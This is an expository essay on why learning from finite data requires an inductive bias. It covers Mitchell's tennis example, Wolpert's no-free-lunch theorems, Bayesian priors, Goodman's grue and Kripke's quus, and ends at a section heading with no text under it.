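# Why learning from finite data needs an inductive bias

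## What an inductive bias is

Machine learning is the study of computer programs that get better at a task by using examples. In its most common form, supervised learning, a program receives a finite set of inputs paired with the right outputs and then has to predict the outputs for new inputs. A spam filter, for instance, learns from thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and then has to classify new emails. Statisticians face the same problem when they fit a curve to measurements. Philosophers call it the problem of induction, and trace it to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed.

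Any finite set of examples fits many different functions, and those functions disagree about cases outside the set. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one function over another that fits the examples equally well. ("Learner" here means any procedure that takes in examples and returns a function, whether a person or a machine carries it out.)

The *target function* is the true rule from inputs to outputs that the learner is trying to find. The *training data* are the finite set of input-output examples the learner receives. The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions the learner can return. *Generalisation* means giving right outputs on inputs that were not in the training data. In Bayesian statistics, an inductive bias takes the form of a *prior*, a probability distribution over functions held before seeing the data.

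### Good days for tennis

In a toy problem, we can count everything. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used one about a friend's favourite water sport in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook. The essayist and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adapted it to tennis, with fewer attributes, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*.

The task is to learn which days are good for tennis. A record of a day gives the sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), the temperature (warm or cold), the humidity (normal or high) and the wind (strong or weak), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. The training data are three of them:

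| Sky | Temperature | Humidity | Wind | Good for tennis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Yes |
| Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | No |
| Sunny | Warm | High | Weak | Yes |

Suppose the learner considers only rules that, for each attribute, either fix one value or leave it open. These include "sunny and warm, whatever the humidity and wind" but not "sunny or warm". Sky has four options (three values, or open) and each of the other attributes has three, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules. One more rule, which accepts no day, brings the total to 109.

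A rule that accepts both good days must leave the wind open, because the wind was strong on one and weak on the other. For sky, temperature and humidity it can either fix the value that the two days share or leave the attribute open, so eight rules accept both. Two of these eight leave sky and temperature both open and therefore accept the rainy, cold day as well. That leaves six:

- sunny
- warm
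- sunny and warm
- sunny and humid
- warm and humid
- sunny, warm and humid

Without the restriction, a rule can accept any set of days, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible rules for 24 days. Each example settles the answer for one day and leaves every other day free, so three examples leave 2²¹ = 2,097,152 rules that fit perfectly.

The two learners differ on the 21 days that neither has seen. All six surviving rules reject the seven unseen days that are neither sunny nor warm. The rules split on the other fourteen. For example, three of the six accept a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, and two accept a cloudy, warm, humid one. But for every unseen day, exactly half of the two million sets accept it and half reject it.

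The gap widens quickly as the number of attributes grows. With forty yes-or-no attributes, there are about a trillion possible days. Yudkowsky calculates that 64 examples could still be enough to single out one rule that fixes each attribute or leaves it open, if each example eliminated half of the remaining rules. A learner that allowed every set of days would need to see all trillion days.

### Mitchell's argument

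Mitchell made the general point in a 1980 Rutgers University technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By bias he meant anything that leads a learner to pick one generalisation over its rivals, apart from the requirement that it fit every training example. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review for astronomers, still starts from that definition.

He considers a learner that admits every function and judges functions only by whether they fit the training data. For any input outside the data, changing a fitting function's output on that input alone produces another function that fits exactly as well. The fitting functions therefore come in pairs that disagree about the new input, so the learner has no reason to prefer one answer over the other and can only repeat the examples it has stored.

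A vote among the functions that fit would tie on every unseen input, for the reason just given. The learner could break the tie by picking the narrowest rule that fits, which accepts the good days already seen and rejects all others. But a preference for narrow rules is a bias that does not come from the data.

In the 1997 chapter Mitchell turned the idea into a formal definition. Write L(x, D) for the output that learner L gives on a new input x after training on data D. The inductive bias of L is a minimal set of assumptions B from which, together with D and x, that output follows by deduction:

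B ∧ D ∧ x ⊢ L(x, D)

The bias is what one would have to add to the examples to turn the learner's guess into a proof. Mitchell used this definition to rank three learners by the strength of their biases, and the tennis data illustrate the ranking. A rote learner, which looks up stored examples and otherwise gives no answer, needs no assumptions and classifies none of the 21 unseen days. A learner that answers only when all the surviving rules agree assumes that the target function is among the 109, and it classifies seven days. A third learner, which returns the narrowest surviving rule ("sunny, warm and humid"), also assumes that a day is bad unless proven otherwise, and it classifies all 21.

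A learner that gives more answers does not necessarily get more of them right. If the target function is "sunny or normal humidity", which also fits the three examples, the second learner is wrong on four of its seven days.

Mitchell's definition suits learners whose assumptions can be stated in a sentence. Nobody knows how to write down B for a large neural network, but the network clearly has a bias because it gives outputs on new inputs.

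### Ruling functions out and ranking them

The learner with 109 rules has a *restriction bias*: it excludes some functions from consideration. A *preference bias* ranks or weights functions without excluding any. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates preference bias with decision trees, which classify an input by asking a sequence of questions about its attributes. A decision tree can represent any yes-or-no function of the attributes, but the usual learning algorithms favour small trees, so they return a complicated function only when simpler ones don't fit the data.

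A restriction bias can leave the learner with no rule to return. Suppose the learner sees two more good days, one sunny and cold, the other cloudy and warm. None of the 109 rules now fits all five examples. Poole and Mackworth note that a single mislabelled example can have the same effect. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes on Mitchell's textbook, generally recommends a preference bias over a restriction bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, even for very flexible models. However, a well-chosen restriction reduces the number of examples needed, because a smaller class is easier to narrow down.

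A preference bias is still a commitment. Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm has assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. For example, a learner that prefers small trees will do badly, at least for a long time, on a target function that only a huge tree can represent.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

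Probability theory puts restrictions and preferences on one scale. Let P(f) be the prior probability of function f, and P(D | f) the probability of the training data if f is the target function. Bayes' rule gives the probability of f after the data:

P(f | D) = P(D | f) × P(f) / P(D)

Write the same line for a second function g and divide one by the other. P(D) cancels, which leaves

P(f | D) / P(g | D) = [P(D | f) / P(D | g)] × [P(f) / P(g)]

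If f and g fit the data equally well, the first bracket equals 1, so the odds between them are the same after the data as before. More data can change the odds only if it includes a case on which f and g differ. Until then, the odds depend only on the prior.

In these terms, a restriction bias is a prior that gives some functions probability zero, which no amount of data can raise. If the tennis learner treats its 109 rules as equally likely, each starts at 1/109, and each rule that fits the data ends at 1/6. The learner then gives a sunny, warm day with normal humidity a probability of 3/6 of being good. A learner that spreads its prior evenly over all 16,777,216 sets gives every unseen day a probability of 1/2, however many other days it has seen, so it cannot generalise.

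A preference bias gives every function some probability, but gives some functions more than others. For example, a prior could put half its probability evenly on the 109 rules and the other half evenly on the 16,777,107 remaining sets. Each rule would then be about 154,000 times as probable as any one of the other sets. Both "sunny" and "sunny or warm" fit the three examples, so "sunny" would still be about 154,000 times as probable after the learner sees them. The two further good days that the restricted learner could not handle would rule out "sunny" but not "sunny or warm".

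This prior is crude, with a single step between favoured and unfavoured rules. Griffiths describes a smoother prior for fitting curves in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*. The hypothesis class is all polynomials up to the eighth degree, and the prior makes large coefficients less and less probable as the power of x rises. The learner produces a nearly simple curve when it has few data points, but can still learn any eighth-degree polynomial given enough data.

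### Other meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" in a different sense. The bias of a fitted function at an input x is f(x) − E[h(x)], where f is the target function, h is the function the learner returns, and E is an average over the training sets the learner might have received. Griffiths simulated fits to a quadratic target function, using 100 training sets of ten noisy points each. Straight-line fits had a high bias, meaning their average was far from the true curve. Eighth-degree polynomials had a low bias, but the individual fits varied widely from one training set to the next.

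Unlike inductive bias, statistical bias depends on the target function. If the target had been a straight line, the straight-line learner would have had little or no statistical bias. Its inductive bias would have been the same, because it returns a straight line whatever the target is.

In everyday speech and in law, bias means prejudice or unfair treatment. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026), written for lawyers and judges, Tara Emory and Maura Grossman distinguish this from a tendency, using the example of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die is cheating, but pupils whose teacher has challenged them to roll as many sixes as they can, by any means, may use an identical die without being unfair to anyone. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) proposes a definition that covers all these uses: a bias is a departure from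 some symmetry that the context makes relevant. It treats asymmetry in drawing conclusions from data as unavoidable under uncertainty.

The meanings can overlap, however, because an assumption that fills a gap in the data can also lead to unfair treatment. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the example of a sleeping drug whose clinical trials ignored metabolic differences between men and women. Because of the simple assumption that everybody had the same metabolism, women took doses that were too high. Johnson argues that because learning algorithms need such assumptions, they cannot be free of social and political values, even in principle. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg finds parts of that inference too quick, since some reasons for choosing an assumption concern only accuracy, but he agrees that designing a practical algorithm inevitably involves other value judgments.

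### Where the biases sit

A working system's bias has several sources, the earliest being the choice of which features to record. If good tennis days depend on whether a court is free, no learner can discover this from a table that doesn't record court availability. The format of the data also matters. Poole and Mackworth observe in *Limitations*, a section of the third edition of their book (2023), that some algorithms learn well from images stored as grids of pixel values but may fail on the same images in a format designed for gradual download.

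Besides the features, the hypothesis class and the way the learner searches it are also sources of bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, called these representational and procedural bias. In a neural network, which computes its output through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, the architecture (the pattern of connections) determines much of the representational bias. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Wilson describes this as a hard constraint, equivalent to taking a fully connected network, deleting many weights and forcing others to be equal. Keeping all the weights but penalising departures from that pattern during training would turn the restriction into a preference. Wilson argues more broadly that any prior over a network's weights induces a prior over the functions it computes, and that it is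 the prior over functions that governs generalisation.

The training procedure adds its own preferences, through penalties of this sort and through the path the search takes. In large networks, these preferences may matter more than the limits of the hypothesis class. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, argues this and adds that the finding surprised even specialists in statistical learning theory.

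Earlier training is another source of inductive bias. Griffiths stresses that a prior need not be innate, because it reflects everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to a learner before the present data arrive, including experience in other domains. For a language model, that experience is mostly pretraining, the broad first stage of training that later learning builds on. Two models with the same architecture and training procedure can therefore generalise differently from the same few new examples if their pretraining differed.

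## Why the data alone cannot pick the function

Mitchell's argument paired yes-or-no functions that agree on the training data but differ on one new input. A simple counting argument extends this to functions with any number of possible outputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the extended result in a few lines, then use it to ask whether a learner could get its inductive bias from experience.

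### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function is a list of n entries, one output for each input, so there are kⁿ functions. The training data give the target function's output at m of the inputs, where m is less than n. Then:

- Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the training data.
- At any unseen input, each of the k outputs has exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions behind it.

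The data fix m of the list's n entries and leave n − m free. Each free entry can take any of k values, whatever the others are, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ lists fit the data. Fixing the output for one unseen input as well leaves n − m − 1 free entries, and so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ lists. This number is the same for every output, so the lists that fit the data are split evenly among the k possible outputs for that input.

In the tennis problem, n is 24, k is 2 and m is 3, which gives the 2²¹ rules counted earlier. Ebtekar and colleagues use an example with more outputs. Its inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, so n = k = 19, and the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. A cubic rule also fits and gives f(0) = 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. For each of the 19 possible values of f(0), 19¹⁵ of these functions,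 or about 15 quintillion, give that value.

Whatever value a learner gives for f(0), eighteen out of every nineteen functions that fit the examples have a different value there. Using the data more cleverly would not help, because all 19¹⁶ functions would have produced the same three examples. A learner that relies only on those examples must therefore respond in the same way whichever of these functions is the true one.

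### Starting without a preference

A Bayesian can start without a preference by using a uniform prior, which gives every function the same probability, but the tennis learner that did so could not generalise. The count shows that the same is true for any n and k. The functions that fit the data stay equally probable, so the probability of any particular output at an unseen input is kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹/kⁿ⁻ᵐ = 1/k. In the example, each value of f(0) has probability 1/19, as it did before the data arrived. Even after the learner has seen eighteen of the nineteen inputs, nineteen functions remain, one for each possible output at the last input.

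Researchers often test a hypothesis on held-out data, meaning examples they set aside while forming it. Suppose someone draws a function at random from the 19¹⁶ that fit the data and tests it on four more inputs. It passes with probability 1/19⁴, or one in 130,321. Someone who keeps drawing will eventually find a function that passes, but its outputs on the other twelve inputs are still random, and on average fewer than one of them will be right.

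Held-out tests are informative in practice because people test hypotheses they already consider plausible, so they need few attempts. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that testers introduce their bias one hypothesis at a time, by choosing what to test, whereas a Bayesian states the whole bias at the start, in the prior.

### Wolpert's theorem

These two learners had no preferences. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a result about all learners, however strong their preferences. The name "no free lunch" covers this theorem and several related ones. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measures a learner only on inputs outside the training data. Let h be the function the learner returns, and π(q) the probability that a test asks about input q. Let L be the loss, which for present purposes is 0 for a right output and 1 for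 a wrong one. The off-training-set error is

C = Σ π(q) L(f(q), h(q)) / Σ π(q)

where both sums run over the inputs q that are not in the training data. The theorem is that for every training set size m and every possible error c, the sum over all target functions

Σ_f P(C = c | f, m)

is the same for every learner. Dividing by the number of target functions turns the sum into an average in which each target counts equally. With two possible outputs, every learner's average error on unseen inputs is 1/2, and with nineteen it is 18/19. A companion theorem covers a single training set: if the prior over targets is uniform, the probability of each error given that training set is also the same for every learner.

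The theorem requires finitely many inputs and outputs, and the training data may depend on the target only through its values at the observed inputs. Under these conditions, it follows from counting the targets that fit any given error-free training set. Each combination of outputs on the unseen inputs occurs exactly once among those targets, so whatever function the learner returns matches them on those inputs as often as any other function would.

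Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example of the same effect that is small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. One learner predicts T on the first day and then expects each day to repeat the day before. Another also starts with T but then expects a reversal each day.

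| Actual history | Errors when expecting repeats | Errors when expecting reversals |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both columns contain one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same is true of the other 126 learners.

This limit applies even to cross-validation, a common way to choose between learners. It trains each candidate on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and keeps the one with the best score. Anti-cross-validation follows the same procedure but keeps the one with the worst score. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation has the lower error on unseen inputs for as many targets as cross-validation does. Schaffer (1994) had already proved a parallel result in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, that good performance in some learning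 situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others.

Whether some learners beat others on average depends on the choice of loss, and Wolpert (1995) noted that some do under squared error. In the nineteen-number example, a learner that always answers 9 has an average squared error of 30 over all targets, while one that always answers 0 has 111. But this advantage comes from answering near the middle of the range, not from the training data.

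The restriction to unseen inputs also matters when there are few inputs. A tennis learner that memorises three days and guesses the rest will be right on about 56% of all 24 days, because three of its answers are certain. Wolpert's *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) describes the restriction as a tool for separating memory from generalisation. With many inputs, the restriction makes almost no difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with forty yes-or-no attributes, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the expected errors over all inputs and over unseen inputs differ by less than about one part in a million.

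### Hume's problem

The theorems bear on Hume's question about what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. Logic alone cannot justify such inferences, because even though the sun has always risen before, there is no contradiction in its failing to rise tomorrow. Defending them on the grounds that they have worked so far is circular, because it assumes that what has worked in the past will work in the future.

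Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the first half of Hume's argument. For any learner, there are logically possible situations in which it does badly, so no proof from logic and mathematics alone can show that it will do well. Wolpert had similarly concluded in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who fits a function to data and relies on it beyond that data is making an assumption about the physical universe.

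The theorems do not cover the second half of the argument, which is about experience. In practice, people do justify their biases by experience. Engineers choose a network design because it worked on earlier problems, and their sense of what is plausible comes from a lifetime of learning and, before that, from evolution.

### Learning a bias from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that learning which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. In a series of N problems, each with its own target function from n inputs to k outputs, there are K = kⁿ possible functions for each target. If the learner has finished r < N problems and knows those r targets completely, Kᴺ⁻ʳ series of targets are consistent with everything it has seen. Each of the K functions is the next target in exactly Kᴺ⁻ʳ⁻¹ of those series.

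To prove this, we number all the functions from 1 to K. The whole series is then a single function from each problem's number to its target's number. This function has N possible inputs and K possible outputs, and the learner has observed r of its values. The result follows from the earlier count, with N, K and r in place of n, k and m.

Suppose a learner knows exactly which days each of a hundred friends likes for tennis, and every friend's taste matches one of the 109 simple rules. Judging by the count alone, all 16,777,216 possible tastes are still equally open for the next friend. Three examples of that friend's taste would not help with the other 21 days. If we treat each combination of a friend and a day as one input, the original count applies again, and the functions that fit the data split evenly on every combination the learner has not seen.

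The same difficulty arises in evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. There are no mutations. Each day brings one input x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x for that input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor gives the right output for all three. Will the survivors do better than chance on a new input on the fourth day?

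If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, creatures that survive the first three days are no more likely than the others were to survive the next one. One creature in 6,859 survives the first three days, and only one in nineteen of those survives the fourth. The calculation is the same as for a Bayesian with a uniform prior, with the original population corresponding to the prior and selection to Bayes' rule.

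A small initial bias changes the outcome. Suppose that one creature in a thousand computes f(x) = x and the others are spread evenly over all the functions. After three days, about 87% of the survivors compute f(x) = x, and about 88% of all survivors live through the fourth day. Selection can turn a slight bias into a strong one, provided the bias already favours the right function. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution did start with a bias, because molecules form simple computing arrangements more easily than complicated ones.

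Their theorem is therefore compatible with the fact that people and machines learn useful biases from experience. It implies that some earlier bias, which did not come from the data, must connect the past problems to the new one.

### The objection to the uniform average

Wolpert's sum counts every target function once, and critics have questioned whether that average matters. Counting each function once is equivalent to choosing every output independently and uniformly at random. For example, of all yes-or-no functions on 1,000 inputs, more than 99.8% output "yes" on between 45% and 55% of them. Functions with a pattern that a learner could use are a tiny minority, so they hardly affect the average. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the mathematics of Schaffer's conservation law but argued that its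 way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, where nobody can learn anything from examples.

Wolpert denies that his theorems assume a universe of this kind. He argues that the learners still come out equal if one averages over all possible priors instead of over all functions. He adds that choosing a learner requires committing to a particular kind of non-uniformity, because knowing only that the real world is non-uniform does not tell anyone which learner to use. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) commits to a prior that favours functions with short descriptions, and proves that under this prior there is a free lunch.

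Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the move to priors unconvincing because it raises the question of the uniform average again, this time about priors instead of functions. They have a point, since if every prior counts equally, the average of all the priors is the uniform prior over functions, and a learner's expected error does not change. They also think that critics who try to show that the world is orderly concede too much, because those critics then face Hume's problem again. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform weighting and has not done so.

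The conclusion that all learners are equally good depends on the weighting. A weaker result needs no average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Suppose the learner sees some inputs, with any labels, and returns a function h. Let the target agree with those labels on the seen inputs and differ from h on every other input. The learner is then wrong on every unseen input, while a learner that returns this target whatever the data is right on all of them.

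Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, that does not fix the inputs in advance. If the training data contain at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, then for any learner there is a situation in which its expected error over all inputs is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no errors. So no learner succeeds in every situation, and every learner still needs an inductive bias.

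### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection is that the theorems treat a learner as a fixed rule that takes in data and returns a function. Many standard methods also take a model as input, which may be a hypothesis class or a prior. The user supplies the bias for each problem through this model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the method is good without specifying the model, though one can ask whether it uses a given model well.

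For some methods there is a proof that they do. Empirical risk minimisation returns the function in the hypothesis class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Assume that the m training examples and all future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the class contains |F| functions. Then the expected error of the returned function exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

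√(ln |F| / 2m)

In the tennis problem with forty yes-or-no attributes, there are about a trillion possible days and 12 quintillion rules that fix each attribute or leave it open. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives 0.047, so the learner's expected error is within about five percentage points of the best rule's, whatever the target function is. The opposite method, which returns the rule with the *most* errors on the training data, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst rule's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is wrong to call the two methods equally justified, and they make the same argument for cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

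The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, under which the two methods have the same average error, because that average is uniform over all targets and almost every target is patternless. If all trillion days are equally likely and their labels are random, the expected error of the best of the 12 quintillion rules is within about five millionths of 1/2, and so is that of the worst. Both methods still do what the guarantee promises, but no rule in the class is likely to predict meaningfully better than chance.

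In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends a related kind of guarantee against Wolpert's criticism. His meta-inductive methods track a pool of predictors and give more weight to those with better records. In the long run, such a method does nearly as well as the best predictor in the pool, whatever sequence of events occurs. Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem, since every method still has the same average performance over all sequences. Both can be right, because a method may lose slightly on many sequences and win heavily on a few. If no predictor in the pool is better than chance, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the method will be either.

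A guarantee relative to a model does not justify the choice of model. The formula above depends only on how many functions the class contains, so any other collection of 12 quintillion sets of days would have the same guarantee, even one chosen at random. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, observe that a learner can find nearly the best function in its class even when the best one is bad. People still judge informally whether a class suits the task, based on what they know or are willing to assume about the task.

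The argument also fits neural networks less well than it fits simpler methods. Much of a large network's bias may come from its training procedure rather than its hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the clean division between a neutral method and a model chosen by the user then no longer holds.

Where the division does hold, the user still has to defend the model. Here Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a slip in Hume's reasoning. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A tennis learner can rely on a modest belief about a friend's tastes. That belief probably rests on earlier observations of people, which needed their own assumptions, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that this chain of justifications threatens to be endless.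 It soon reaches assumptions that nobody arrived at by machine learning, and justifying those is Hume's original problem.

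## Rules that fit the same examples, and what makes one natural

People rarely notice their assumptions in a learning problem because most other people share them. In the nineteen-number example, where f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, nearly everyone guesses that f(x) = x, although about 288 quintillion functions fit these values. It is hard to explain why this function is a better guess than the others without assuming the answer. Philosophers have looked for the reason in the world, in the language people use to describe it, and in the learner.

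### Two small families

Ebtekar and colleagues set the usual guess against a rival:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic is modulo 19, which means dividing each result by 19 and keeping the remainder. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the three factors is zero, so f₂ agrees with f₁. At each of the sixteen unseen inputs, 19 divides none of the factors. Because 19 is prime, it doesn't divide their product either, so the two functions disagree. At 0, for example, the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 361 (19 × 19) leaves 9, so f₂(0) = 9 while f₁(0) = 0.

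Expanding the rival rule and reducing its coefficients modulo 19 gives f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. At x = 8, this equals 512 − 256 − 48 + 9 = 217 = 11 × 19 + 8, so the output is 8, as required.

One might prefer f₁ because it belongs to a smaller family. There are 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, but 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three. Whatever the three outputs had been, nineteen of these polynomials would have fitted them, whereas most sets of three outputs fit no straight line.

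However, f₂ also belongs to the family of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In either family, two examples determine one function, which can be checked against the third example. Both f₁ and f₂ match it, which would happen one time in nineteen if the third output were random.

A learner restricted to the second family usually does badly if the target function is f₁, and a learner restricted to straight lines does equally badly if the target is f₂. A function from the second family can match f₁ at three inputs only if those inputs add up to 4 modulo 19, as 4, 8 and 11 do. This is true of 51 of the 969 possible sets of three inputs, and straight lines can match f₂ on the same 51 sets.

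Ebtekar and colleagues admit that the second family may feel like cheating, since they took its leading terms from f₂ after seeing the data. Committing to a family before the data arrive is not cheating, and nobody would have committed to this one, but that is a fact about what people think of in advance. Anyone who had happened to write it down beforehand could claim the same success as someone who had written down the straight lines.

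A general rule of preferring polynomials of low degree does not help either. The function f₃(x) = 10⌊x/10⌋ is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest. Most people would call it simple, but as a polynomial modulo 19 it has degree 18, the highest that any function on nineteen inputs can need. A learner that always returns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits will, after eighteen examples, return one of degree 17 or less. That polynomial cannot be f₃, so the learner gets the remaining input wrong, whichever input that is.

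### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same kind of tie in everyday words. His example, from lectures he gave in London in 1953, appears in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955; fourth edition 1983). Let t be some future time. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue, and a grue emerald first examined after t has been blue all along.

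Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one of them has also been grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses conflict about the first emerald examined after t, which will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

The natural complaint is that "grue" is a rigged word because its definition mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic of induction, proposed in the 1940s that only words without such references are fit for prediction. Goodman replied by introducing a partner for "grue". A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out, each pair of words can then define the other:

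| Word | Applies to things examined before t if they are | Applies to all other things if they are |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need to mention a time to define "green". The definitions have the same form in both directions, so no rule based on that form can favour "green".

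A similar change of vocabulary reverses the roles of f₁ and f₂. Suppose a community writes y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) wherever other people write the output y for input x. Its records of the three examples look the same as everyone else's. But in this notation, f₂ is the function whose reported output equals its input, and f₁ is a cubic. The family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ becomes the straight lines, so the other family looks tailored to the data to this community.

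The philosopher of science John Norton argues that this symmetry is the only new part of Goodman's riddle. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004), he points out that people had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman added an argument that no theory of induction could justify choosing one continuation over another, because any reason for favouring "green" would also apply to "grue".

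### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke applied a similar puzzle to the meaning of words in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called *quus*. If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is their sum. Otherwise it is 5.

Kripke supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he has always used the word "plus" to mean quus, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. To be faithful to his past usage, he should then answer 5. Every sum he has done fits both functions. A learner that has seen only sums of numbers below 57 is in the same position, but the sceptic also asks what fact about Kripke, including everything that has gone through his mind, makes it true that he meant plus.

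Kripke considers several answers to the sceptic. He might say that he learned a general procedure of counting out two heaps, putting them together and counting the result. But his past use of "count" is also finite, and it fits a deviant operation that matches counting only for small heaps. He might appeal to how he is disposed to answer. But people have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, and they are disposed to make mistakes with some shorter ones. He also cannot say that plus is the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact here.

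Goodman's riddle assumes that "green" means green. If Kripke's sceptic is right, a teacher who states the rule in words to exclude the unwanted functions only adds a finite number of further examples of how people have used words.

### Shorter descriptions

The most obvious advantage of f₁ is that it is shorter to write down. Shortness explains more than low degree does, because "ten times the integer part of x/10" is also short. It also explains why f₂ feels rigged. Yudkowsky argues in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that a useful concept has a simple boundary around a cluster of similar things. Without that requirement, one could draw a jagged boundary around whatever one had seen so far, which would take as long to describe as the observations themselves. The formula for f₂ comes close to repeating the observations, since it contains all three observed inputs. Yudkowsky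 concedes that the advice is partly circular, because finding the clusters already requires some way of dividing things up.

However, length depends on the language, and f₂ is the shorter function to write in the altered notation. Larry Muhlstein proves a general version of this in *The Relativity of Induction* (2020). For any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, and any ordering of them, there is a language in which their shortest descriptions, ranked by length, follow that order. The proof is easy, because a description language is only a computable pairing of strings with hypotheses, and the shortest strings can always be given to the preferred hypotheses. The result covers programming languages as well as notations. Asking for the simplest language does not help either. Any language powerful enough to describe everything can simulate any other with the addition of a translator,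 so each language counts as simplest when the others are defined in terms of it.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the converse point that any prior can be rewritten as a preference for short descriptions, by giving each hypothesis of probability p a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. If a learner gives f₂ a probability of 1/2 and f₁ a probability of 1/1,024, then f₂ has a one-bit code and f₁ has a ten-bit code, so the learner prefers the function that is simpler in that code. "Prefer the simpler rule" therefore excludes no prior until someone specifies the description language.

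In practice, nobody invents a language to suit three examples. School algebra existed long before anyone wrote down f(4) = 4, so its notation was not designed to make f₁ short. But whether the shortness of f₁ is a good reason to expect it depends on how algebra got its symbols and whether they suit the problem.

Even in a fixed language, brevity may be a good guide in one field and a poor one in another. For this reason, Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning* against treating simplicity as a universal rule. They say that to justify it as one, people would have to confirm it in every domain, including those nobody has observed. The justification must therefore either remain incomplete or rely on the kind of induction it was meant to support.

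### Words with a track record

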